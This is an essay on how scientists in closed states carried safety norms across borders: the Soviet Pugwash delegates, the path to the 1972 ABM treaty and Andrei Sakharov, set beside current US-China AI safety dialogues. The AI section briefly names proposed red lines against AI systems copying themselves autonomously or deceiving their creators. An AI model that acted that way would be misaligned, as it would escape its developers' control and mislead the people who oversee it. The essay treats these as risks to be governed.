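# Scientists inside authoritarian states as channels for AI safety cooperation

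## How scientists carry ideas between rival states

Since the 1950s, scientists from rival states have met to discuss the dangers of technologies that they understand better than their governments do. Many of them came from closed states, which control their scientists' travel, publications and foreign contacts and punish unapproved speech. The Soviet Union was a closed state for nearly all of its history, and China is one now. Physicists in both countries took arguments about nuclear weapons to their own leaders and to colleagues abroad, with uneven results, and Chinese computer scientists have begun to do something similar with artificial intelligence (AI). The question is whether researchers who need permission to travel, and who may lose their careers over a remark, can still help spread safety norms across borders. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what developers or states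 must or must not do with a dangerous technology, such as the long-standing expectation that nobody explodes nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

Most of these meetings take place outside official diplomacy. Track II talks are unofficial talks between people from rival states who do not represent their governments. Track 1.5 talks include officials, who attend in a personal capacity. Experts at the United States Institute of Peace value both formats because participants can go beyond their governments' talking points and the channel can stay open after formal talks break down. They add that people in Track II talks usually know their government's position but need not defend it. It is risky to assume this of participants from a closed state. Many American scientists hoped that their exchanges with the Soviet Academy of Sciences would be fairly free of government interference. But the academy's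 institutes were government institutions, as the National Research Council pointed out in *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), so Soviet delegates were state employees, and they needed the state's permission to travel. Both governments also watched the exchanges and could control them through visas.

An approved intermediary is a scientist whom the state permits to meet foreigners and who keeps access to its leaders. A dissident is a scientist who criticises the state in public without its permission. One person can be both at different times, as the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov was. Intermediaries usually watch what they say to keep their access, which makes it hard for foreigners to know how much of what they say is sincere.

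### AI safety and the nuclear precedent

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Such harm can come from misuse, where people use a capable system for cyberattacks or to build weapons of mass destruction, or from loss of control, where a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Developers and outside examiners test systems for dangerous abilities, ideally before release. Chinese and Western scientists proposed norms to address these concerns at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice. Gardels prints their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories want developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself autonomously or deceiving its creators. Systems below certain levels of ability would need only limited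 testing. Above those levels, developers would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the probability of harm is low, because tests alone give only a coarse picture of a system.

People who wanted rival states to agree on norms of this kind soon looked to the nuclear precedent. In July 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé, writing on the commentary site Project Syndicate, called on scientists, technologists and philosophers from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Their model was the Pugwash conferences on nuclear danger, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957 with 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. A year later Gardels compared IDAIS to Pugwash, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Pugwash as an example for the profession to follow. By then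 Pugwash was taking up AI itself. In July 2026 it helped to organise a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, where its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, compared the present with the dawn of the nuclear age, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The participants urged world leaders to halt the nuclear and AI arms races together, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace*.

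Scholars disagree about how well the nuclear precedent fits AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies have peaceful and harmful uses, both could do damage on the scale of whole societies, and great powers compete over both. Critics answer that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear remedy would not work for AI. Some current advice on diplomacy already moves away from the nuclear model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange technical practices rather than pursue arms-control-style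 bargaining.

Soviet weapons physicists worked for the state, whereas many leading AI researchers work for companies. A company can therefore adopt a norm that its government has not. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that although China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the pledges for companies. Gardels rests his hopes on "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside, but AI researchers with that knowledge may rarely be disinterested, because those at companies have employers with money at stake.

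### Five steps from contact to verification

For scientists to carry a norm from one state to another, five things have to happen: contact, persuasion, access to leaders, adoption as policy, and verification. This list is a tool for comparing cases, not an established theory. The steps do not always happen in this order. For example, scientists may work out how to verify an agreement years before any leader wants one.

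Contact means that people from the two sides meet and can discuss the same subject. A state can prevent it by withholding a passport or a visa, but contact can also fail when both sides attend. When American and Chinese delegations held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that each side should send both senior officials and technical experts.

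Exchanges between scientists persuade only if someone changes their mind or at least takes home a new argument. Some scientists may come for other purposes. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the Soviet side had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to gather information outside their agreed fields of study, according to the National Research Council. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), which is otherwise hopeful about talks among scientists, cautions that scientific training does not protect against partisanship. Where the state punishes unapproved speech, a delegate who has changed their mind may also have good reason to hide it.

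A persuaded scientist then needs a way to reach the people who decide. Specialists in unofficial diplomacy call such routes "transfer" mechanisms, and they include confidential briefings and memos. USIP's experts think that Track II and Track 1.5 talks succeed most often when they have some connection to official policy. A closed state has few such routes, though one good route may be enough. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, when the Soviet system loosened, such advocates could argue more freely but achieved less, probably because power had spread and persuading a handful of leaders was no longer enough. Access through a handful of leaders is also fragile, since it can end when a patron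 dies or a scientist gives offence.

Leaders may listen to scientists and still reject their ideas. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in person to support international control of atomic energy, and in 1946 the United States proposed such control to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one interpretation that Hatz reports, it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. A government may also adopt scientists' vocabulary without changing what it does. Chatham House warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe "independent" expertise for their own ends.

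Verification means checking by measurement or inspection that a state does what it says. It fails when nobody can measure the forbidden activity, or when the state keeps inspectors out. It also becomes riskier as the technology grows more complex, because each side may expose sensitive information to the other. One of the studies in Hatz's review found that American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety depended heavily on trust for this reason. To address this difficulty for AI, the Venice signatories proposed independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted funding for safety and verification research to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

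### The problem of proving influence

When a government adopts a policy that its scientists urged, the scientists may have caused the change, or the leaders may have wanted the policy anyway and found the scientists convenient. Records of what leaders read and said before they decided could settle the question, but they are mostly closed. Evangelista, who worked in the Soviet archives, found less there than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation with him in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). Much of the remaining evidence comes from the participants. Three of them tell their story in Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, partly to encourage fellow scientists to watch for similar opportunities. They should know whom they met and what they said, but they are poorly placed to judge what would have happened without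 them. There are also too few cases for statistical comparison, and several involve the same people.

The sharpest dispute concerns the end of the Cold War. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a study based on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that peace activists and scientists from abroad at times played a crucial role by supplying information and ideas to a closed society and encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. Many observers think their influence was negligible. One popular alternative credits Ronald Reagan's hard line, a view that Abrams (2001) calls a conservative mythology in a review of *Unarmed Forces*.

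Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make a more careful objection in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They argue that Soviet economic decline in the 1980s was much more severe than earlier scholars had assumed, and that the new ideas were largely a response to it. In their view, the more clearly economic pressure favoured one policy, the less it mattered which adviser proposed it, since another would have proposed much the same thing. They therefore looked at hard-liners in the Soviet leadership, who felt the same economic pressure but resisted the new ideas. If even the hard-liners came to favour retreat, the new ideas can explain little of it.

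Brooks and Wohlforth accept that material pressure never completely dictates a policy, which leaves room for scientists to have had some influence. Economic decline can explain why a government wanted to spend less on arms, but it explains much less well why the government chose a particular limit on a particular weapon at a particular time. The claim that scientists influenced a policy is therefore strongest when the policy is specific and matches what they had proposed, and when a dated document shows a leader using their argument before the decision.

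### How the Soviet state managed its scientists

Most Soviet academic research took place in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences. Membership of the academy brought prestige and sometimes direct access to the country's leaders, but not freedom to speak abroad. Foreign organisers of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, kept asking Soviet delegates about plans for rockets and satellites. The delegates had no authority to answer, so they avoided the question, which puzzled the foreign press. In July 1956 the academy's acting president asked the Soviet leader for instructions in a top-secret letter, *Note of Academician I. P. Bardin to N. S. Khrushchev*. Bardin (1956) wrote that attempts to settle the matter at lower levels had failed. It took seven weeks to resolve. The Presidium, the highest body of the Communist Party, discussed the question at two meetings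 in August and then allowed the academy to report on satellite research "in general form".

Soviet scientists needed separate approval to travel abroad. According to the Israeli website JDoc, a Soviet citizen bound for a capitalist or developing country first filled in numerous questionnaires. The KGB, the security police, then wrote an assessment, and a party commission on foreign travel reviewed the file before the foreign ministry prepared a passport and requested a visa. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, by the historian Robert Byrnes, reports that when American universities invited senior scholars who also held academy posts to lecture, the ministry of higher education usually declined on their behalf without telling them. In an account recorded by Centropa, an oral-history project, an academy scientist lost the right to travel for six years after an interpreter's report,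 and regained it when a well-connected former supervisor put pressure on the academy's foreign department and its KGB representatives.

Secret work could bring a scientist close to power, but it also gave the state a reason to keep that scientist in the country. A Soviet ambassador promised that nobody would wait more than five years after sensitive defence work for permission to leave. JTA reported in *Western Scietists Asks Soviets to Release Jewish Scientists* that a delegation of Western scientists answered with the case of the biologist Vladimir Katz. The authorities had refused Katz an exit visa for 16 years because of a brief job in 1965 at an institute with ministry connections.

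The Soviet state also controlled scientists at home. Official institutions needed special permission to receive foreign visitors. In *The Kitchen and the Dacha*, Gerovitch (2024) recounts how the Leningrad mathematician Vladimir Rokhlin let an American guest of the academy speak at a university seminar. About 200 people came, and the dean sternly reprimanded Rokhlin. The story rests on a colleague's memory, and Gerovitch warns that such recollections can mix up details. Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) reproduces a 16-page report on the physicist Lev Landau, which the chairman of the KGB sent to the party's Central Committee, at its request, in December 1957. The report begins with Landau's background, including his father's arrest for sabotage and his own arrest in the late 1930s, after which the police released him because he was a prominent scientist.

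The Soviet authorities punished some prominent scientists who protested. In 1968 nearly 100 mathematicians signed an open letter objecting that a dissident colleague, Aleksandr Esenin-Volpin, had been forcibly confined in a psychiatric hospital. The authorities put party loyalists in charge of the mathematics faculty at Moscow University and barred the signers from foreign travel, as Gerovitch (2016) recounts in *Creative Discomfort*. One signer, Israel Gelfand, had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. His weekly seminar continued, and foreign mathematicians visiting Moscow spoke at it.

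## Pugwash and the Soviet decision to limit missile defence, 1957–1972

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, that warned of nuclear war and called for an end to the arms race. Russell had sent a draft to 17 proposed signatories, including one Soviet, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously friendly answer, confirmed by the Communist Party's Presidium, and asked for a meeting to edit the text. The meeting never took place, and no Soviet scientist signed. The historian Fabian Lüscher describes the exchange, using the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020).

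The Academy of Sciences nevertheless sent a delegation to a conference on the manifesto in London that August. Its leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, became the central figure in the early Soviet Pugwash group. He was a chemist, a party member since 1932 and one of the academy's senior officials. He reported on his trips to the Central Committee or even to Khrushchev.

In October 1956 Topchiev met Russell and the British physicist Cecil Powell in the Welsh village of Chirk to plan a larger conference. According to Topchiev's notes, Russell said that governments would eventually have to consider what scientists thought, and that disputed political questions would stay off the agenda. Russell then asked about Hungary, where an uprising had begun two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could hardly give a correct account, since he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

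The organisers first planned to meet in India but gave up the idea after the Suez crisis. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, then invited the scientists to his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and paid for the meeting, which took place in July 1957. His patronage also caused difficulties for the scientists, because he was openly friendly towards the Soviet Union and Khrushchev in particular. In 1960 he received the Lenin Peace Prize. A Soviet interpreter recalled that the leadership did not take Eaton's offers of mediation seriously but wanted the publicity. In September 1960 an American news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session would be in Moscow because the State Department refused to admit Chinese physicists. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* treats this report as the last straw in Eaton's relations with the scientists.

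### How the party managed its delegates

The Presidium approved four Soviet delegates for the first conference. Three were scientists: Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and aide, and also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

The party quickly found a use for the new movement. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out to the Central Committee that scientists' calls around the world for an end to nuclear tests could strengthen Soviet demands for disarmament. On 2 August 1957 the committee ordered a press campaign and a mass conference. By 13 August the organisers had collected 198 Soviet scientists' signatures for a statement that praised Pugwash and backed the government's latest proposal, a pause in testing without inspections. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow. The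 chemist Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate, told them that Soviet scientists were happy to find their government sharing their view of nuclear weapons.

Soviet delegates to the second Pugwash conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in the spring of 1958, carried twelve pages of directives. They were to open with a statement about Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous October, and to say that mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They were also to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone and to say that civilian nuclear plants were harmless. Later that year, the directives for a conference at Kitzbühel in Austria also told delegates to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East.

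At Kitzbühel, Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev, which some Western scientists took as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev later told the academy's leaders that his delegation had persuaded these scientists that the telegram instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. Lüscher explains that a delegate would report in this way because Soviet participants had to convince Western colleagues that they could influence policy, and convince the party that they had followed instructions.

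The Soviet delegates' reports are difficult to use as evidence because they were written to please their readers, as were the official statements. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the official statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the very beginning and singled out the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty for provoking them.

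Topchiev could still get a foreign proposal to the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard proposed private disarmament talks among ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev won over Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and the minister responsible for the programme. The three wrote to Khrushchev in June 1958, and the Presidium agreed the same month. The first talks took place only at the end of 1960, after the Moscow conference.

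Topchiev could also keep an idea from a wider Soviet audience. In 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper defending mutual deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy its cities in return. Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee with the comment that Szilard wanted to legalise nuclear weapons and draw up a "cynical price list of cities". He advised against printing it in the Soviet Union because the editors would have to attach a sharp criticism, which would damage relations with Szilard, a useful colleague. The party leadership thus knew of American thinking about deterrence by 1959, though with Topchiev's hostile comment attached.

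The physicist Victor Weisskopf, an American delegate to Pugwash conferences, remembered that Soviet delegates always represented their government while Western ones spoke for themselves. He thought the contact worthwhile because people so close to power could quickly pass on what they heard. But American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House to make themselves more credible to foreign colleagues (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). In the early 1960s the State Department also barred members of an official advisory board on arms control from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

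Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks suspected it of serving Western imperialism. There is good evidence that the Soviet government tried to use such groups to influence Western debates about arms. It is much less clear whether these attempts affected Western policy (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018).

### The argument against missile defence

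A missile-defence system is designed to destroy incoming missiles before they land. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing interceptors known as anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, and the Soviet Union began to build a system around Moscow. Many Soviet scientists thought that defending a city against nuclear attack was obviously good, but a number of American scientists came to believe that it would make nuclear war more likely.

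Their argument starts from deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because enough of the other's weapons would survive to strike back. A defence that can stop those surviving weapons undermines deterrence, even if the country that builds it has no plan to attack.

An example with invented numbers, for illustration only, shows how. Country A has 1,000 warheads, and country B can intercept 500.

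| Situation | Warheads A can launch | Intercepted by B | Warheads that land on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches its whole force | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| B strikes first and destroys 600 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| A has built up to 2,500, and B strikes first and destroys 60 per cent | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

One result of missile defence is an arms race. Suppose country A believes it must be able to land 500 warheads on country B, even after a surprise attack that destroys 60 per cent of its force. If A has N warheads, 0.4N survive and B's 500 interceptors stop 500 of them, so A needs 0.4N − 500 = 500, which gives N = 2,500. Without B's defence, A would need only 1,250. The interceptors therefore give A a reason to build 1,250 more warheads. B cannot be sure that A wants them only for retaliation, so B has a reason to build more as well.

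The defence also gives B a reason to strike first. If a crisis breaks out while A still has 1,000 warheads, B can wait and risk 500 explosions on its territory, or attack at once and suffer none. If both countries have defences, each faces this choice and knows the other does too. A government that would never start a war in calm times might then attack because it expects the other to.

The example assumes that every interceptor works, which no engineer expected. Even a defence that works badly can cause trouble, because A's planners cannot count on its failing and will probably build for the case in which it works well.

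None of this is persuasive to someone who does not already accept that nuclear weapons are for retaliation. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, so a defence that rewarded striking first would not have troubled its planners. The Soviet government's official goal was general and complete disarmament, not a stable balance of nuclear weapons. The Americans at Pugwash therefore had to explain a whole way of thinking about nuclear war before their point about interceptors made sense, and according to Evangelista and colleagues, they worked hard at it.

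### Persuasion, 1964–1967

At the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he seemed more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after believed that these meetings had changed his mind. This is the best evidence of persuasion in the case, but it comes from the side doing the persuading, and the sources on his views do not all agree.

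He had other chances to hear the argument, because the private talks Szilard had proposed became a regular bilateral group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archival record of the group's American committee, dates the first efforts to organise the group to 1961. Doty, whom the Soviet delegation had reported as a troublemaker in 1960, became its chairman in 1963, when the Ford Foundation began to fund it, and kept the post until 1975. These small meetings probably did more to change minds than the large conferences, because the same people could return to an argument that had failed the first time. But the conferences had introduced them to each other, and in 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy together.

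At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued in front of foreigners for limits on missile defence, and a Soviet military official argued against them. The dispute caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. In a memorandum that year, the weapons physicist Andrei Sakharov, who took no part in these talks, also urged the leadership to accept such limits.

The bilateral group met in Moscow at the end of December 1967. To prepare, the American scientists met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 5 December. Washington had already proposed official talks and was waiting for Moscow to name a date. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of the scientists thought the most useful thing they could do was to get the Soviet government to come to the talks. Two days after the meeting, Doty (1967) sent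 a draft agenda to Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who had led the Soviet Pugwash group since 1964. In it he asked whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defence, and how far they could go if each relied only on its own means of checking the other.

Both delegations were well connected. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Doty, Jerome Wiesner and Franklin Long as past or present members of the president's Science Advisory Committee, which Wiesner had chaired under Kennedy. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, also came. On the Soviet side, Millionshchikov brought physicists, a rocket scientist, a historian and the foreign-policy specialist Georgy Arbatov. Several more people sat at the back and did not join the discussion, and Soviet government officials were among those attending.

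The American notes of the meeting survive in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. Doty began with the case for deterrence. He feared that missile defences and new offensive weapons would make each side doubt that it could still retaliate, assume the worst about the other, and overreact. The engineer Jack Ruina compared the process to a ratchet, which moves forward but never back. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet specialist in radio engineering, asked whether missile defence had prompted the United States to put several warheads on one missile. George Rathjens answered that the new American missiles were indeed a response to the Soviet defences, and perhaps an overreaction.

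It was embarrassing for the scientists to ask Moscow to limit missile defence when the United States had just decided to build a light system of its own. Ruina said the American system was meant mainly to defend against China, and that Soviet policy on missile defence had made it hard for American opponents to stop it.

The Soviet replies were mixed. Shchukin repeated at length the Soviet view that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. Anatoly Blagonravov, the rocket scientist, said that everyone would welcome a perfect shield if one could exist. He doubted that defences drove improvements in offensive missiles, which he thought engineers would pursue anyway. But he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles the other side built, and the American argument that defences would lead to an arms race relied on this point.

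The Soviet participants most welcomed a new American proposal to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. At Udaipur the Americans had wanted to discuss missile defence separately, which Soviet delegates found unnatural and suspicious because they would be giving up their defences while American missiles remained unrestricted. The historian Vladimir Khvostov called the proposal a new development, and Shchukin found it "new, interesting and hopeful". Wiesner acknowledged that the Soviet side had been calling for joint limits for some time. On this point the Americans had moved towards the Soviet position, although the usual account of Pugwash has the Americans teaching and the Soviets learning.

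Wiesner had circulated a paper that set out four options for the superpowers: let the arms race run, ban missile defences and freeze offensive weapons, ban defences and reduce offensive weapons, or limit both at once. Khvostov said that they should concentrate on the last, and added as his private opinion that inspection should come only at a later stage. The 1972 agreements followed much the same plan.

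None of the participants could promise anything. Doty asked whether the Soviet Union would at some point stop adding missiles if American forces stayed as they were. Millionshchikov replied that reductions were mainly a matter of confidence and turned to the Vietnam War, which had already taken up the entire second day. He said he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was pursuing a war that might lead to a military confrontation. Efforts at persuasion on missile defence had made some progress by then, but the war remained a political obstacle.

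### The treaty and its causes

Official negotiations began in 1969, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prevented either from defending its whole territory. Each could keep two defence sites, one around its capital and one around a launch site for long-range missiles. They cut this to one site each in 1974. A separate agreement signed at the same time as the treaty limited offensive missiles. Each side used its own satellites and other instruments to check compliance, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors, which it had long refused to do. The two governments disputed the treaty's meaning in the 1980s, but it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

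Evangelista argues that scientists helped to bring the Soviet government to this point, and his argument depends on their access to the few people who made the decision: Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964; Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin; and the members of a commission on arms control. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal or institutional ties to this group, and so did their superiors in the academy, whom the leaders respected. In the later *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista contrasts this with the United States, where scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. Even surveillance may have helped the case for limiting missile defence reach the Soviet leadership, since Pavlichenko could have reported what he heard directly to them.

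In public and in private talks with the Americans, the Soviet government explained its support for limits using the strategic reasoning that the scientists had discussed. This fits Evangelista's account, but it does not show that Soviet leaders believed the reasoning. They may have used American terms because American negotiators would understand them. Direct evidence that scientists put the case for limits to Brezhnev or Kosygin is very limited, and the secrecy of Soviet decisions makes it hard to know how much this gap matters.

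In one Soviet document, a September 1972 report to the academy, Millionshchikov did credit Pugwash proposals with leading to six agreements, including the ABM treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. But as Evangelista and colleagues note, he was trying to justify continued government support for his group. He was therefore likely to claim as much credit as he could.

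There are at least three other explanations, and they could all be partly true. The first is that Soviet leaders may have doubted that missile defence worked. The American official Spurgeon Keeny wrote in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. Its designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). If his advisers had reached a similar conclusion to Keeny's, Brezhnev could promise not to build more such systems and lose almost nothing. The available evidence does not show how pessimistic they were.

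Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some arms agreement to improve relations with the United States, and Evangelista accepts that this was an important motive. It seems too weak to explain the decision on its own, because leaders who still believed in missile defence could have offered other concessions. It explains much more when combined with doubts about the technology.

The remaining explanation is that the leadership heard the argument from American officials. On 16 January 1964, the month of the Udaipur conference, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, had a long lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster argued that both countries could renounce large ABM systems, and estimated that such a system would cost 15 to 20 billion dollars or more. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the conversation from Dobrynin's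 memoirs. If Dobrynin reported it, Moscow had heard a proposal for mutual restraint before the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation changed his mind.

Scientists did have an advantage over Foster. When an American official urges the Soviet Union to give up its defences, Soviet listeners may suspect that he wants it defenceless. American publications were little more persuasive, since they usually discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. The scientists at Pugwash could argue that limits would make the Soviet Union safer, and Soviet colleagues who had known them for years had more reason to believe they were sincere. A Soviet academician could then make the argument at home as his own.

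Soviet military thinking also shifted during the 1960s, away from striking first and towards being able to retaliate after an attack, which made the American argument easier to accept. Much of the pressure for this shift came from the military. Scientists may have contributed, but the shift was broad and had several possible causes, so their influence on it is harder to establish than their influence on missile defence.

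The case that scientists influenced policy is nonetheless stronger here than in most stories about scientists and the Cold War, because the policy was specific and Soviet participants in the talks had discussed its outline several years earlier. But a dated document in which Brezhnev or Kosygin uses the scientists' argument before deciding is missing. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the scientists made the argument familiar in Moscow and gave leaders a further reason to accept limits they may have wanted anyway.

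### Six claims about Track II talks

A 2022 case study used the treaty to test six claims about what Track II talks achieve. It relied mainly on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, so it re-examines his evidence rather than providing separate confirmation.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talks produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence | American scientists had developed the argument before they brought it to Pugwash |
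| Talks change what participants want | Strong positive evidence | The head of the Soviet delegation became more sympathetic during 1964 |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak positive evidence | Soviet scientists had few other chances to debate the matter, but some people reached the same view without attending |
| Participants carry ideas to governments and change policy | Weak positive evidence | They had access to leaders, but few records show what they told them |
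| Talks share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | The governments did not use Pugwash to exchange plans, but the scientists came to trust each other |
| Talks promote solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence | The treaty improved relations, but had little direct effect on the arms race |

The verdict on new ideas may be slightly too harsh. The American argument did come from outside, but the plan to limit offence and defence together gained support when each side heard the other's objections. The plan did not originate in the talks, since the Soviet government had already proposed something similar, but the talks seem to have helped the Americans understand why Soviet scientists would not discuss missile defence on its own.

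The study assesses the last claim by separating the treaty's effect on diplomacy from its effect on weapons. The 1972 agreements were the first between the two countries to limit their nuclear forces, and they made later negotiations easier, but they did little to slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. A norm against missile defence was easier to adopt because neither could yet build a good one.

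A doctoral researcher in arms control history objected that the study might have chosen Pugwash because it was a famous success. If so, it could not show how well Track II talks usually work. A fair test would include dialogues that led to nothing, which attract fewer historians. The study's author replied that it was meant to show how much such talks could achieve at their best. If a few successes account for most of the value of such talks, a funder needs to know how large those successes can be.

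Another reader questioned calling this case a great success, because the study considered two possibilities about equally likely: that the scientists' argument was crucial, and that Soviet leaders had lost faith in missile defence and would have accepted limits without hearing it. Answering a separate question, the author said Pugwash was probably not strictly necessary for the treaty, because hard bargaining might have led the Soviet side to accept an American proposal. But the author thought that outcome unlikely, and credited Pugwash with the Soviet government's willingness to propose extensive limits itself.

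## Andrei Sakharov as adviser, dissident and exile, 1961–1989

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen-bomb project in 1948 and became one of its leading designers. He never joined the Communist Party, but for about ten years he could take his objections to ministers and sometimes to the head of the government. In 1968 he began to address a worldwide audience instead. The state removed him from weapons work that summer, and in 1980 it confined him to a provincial city, where he stayed until Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, let him return. Sakharov wrote about nuclear arms as an adviser, a dissident and an exile, so his life offers a rough test of what a scientist in a closed state gains and loses by speaking out. The test is rough because the leaders changed too, and Gorbachev was much more willing to listen than the others.

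### Objections from inside the weapons programme

The first issue Sakharov took up was radioactive fallout. From 1957 he argued that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would harm thousands of unknown people through disease and birth defects, and that a single series of tests came to tens of megatons. After one of his memoranda, Kurchatov travelled to Yalta to ask Khrushchev to stop the 1958 tests, without success. This account, like most of what follows about Sakharov's dealings with Khrushchev, comes from an autobiographical essay that The New York Review of Books published in 1974. Sakharov wrote it more than ten years after the events.

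In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of atomic scientists to prepare a new series of tests, which would end a three-year pause and support his policy on Germany at the time of the Berlin Wall. Sakharov passed him a note warning that new tests would undermine the disarmament talks and lead to another round of the arms race, especially in intercontinental missiles and missile defence. Khrushchev answered the note at dinner, in front of the other guests. He said Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists. Khrushchev said he would be "a slob, and not chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

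The tests went ahead despite Sakharov's objections. They included a 50-megaton bomb, by far the most powerful any country has exploded, as the American physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (2017). Sakharov had contradicted the head of the government but kept his standing, and in 1962 the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour for the third time.

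Later in 1962 he tried to stop a large test he thought technically useless. He threatened to resign, and Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the programme, replied that nobody was holding him by the throat. Sakharov then telephoned Khrushchev in Ashkhabad and begged him to intervene. By the time one of Khrushchev's advisers spoke to Sakharov the next day, officials had moved the test earlier and the aircraft was already carrying the bomb to its target. Sakharov wrote that the feeling of impotence stayed with him and did much to change his attitude.

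He may have had more success with a treaty. Talks on a test ban had stalled because the two sides could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions. In 1962 a friend pointed out to Sakharov that underground tests did not spread fallout. A ban covering only the atmosphere, space and the oceans would therefore remove both the contamination and the dispute over monitoring. Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, and the treaty of 1963 followed this plan. But President Eisenhower had made a similar proposal earlier, which the Soviet side had rejected, and the Cuban missile crisis had since frightened both governments. Sakharov claimed only that his initiative may have helped.

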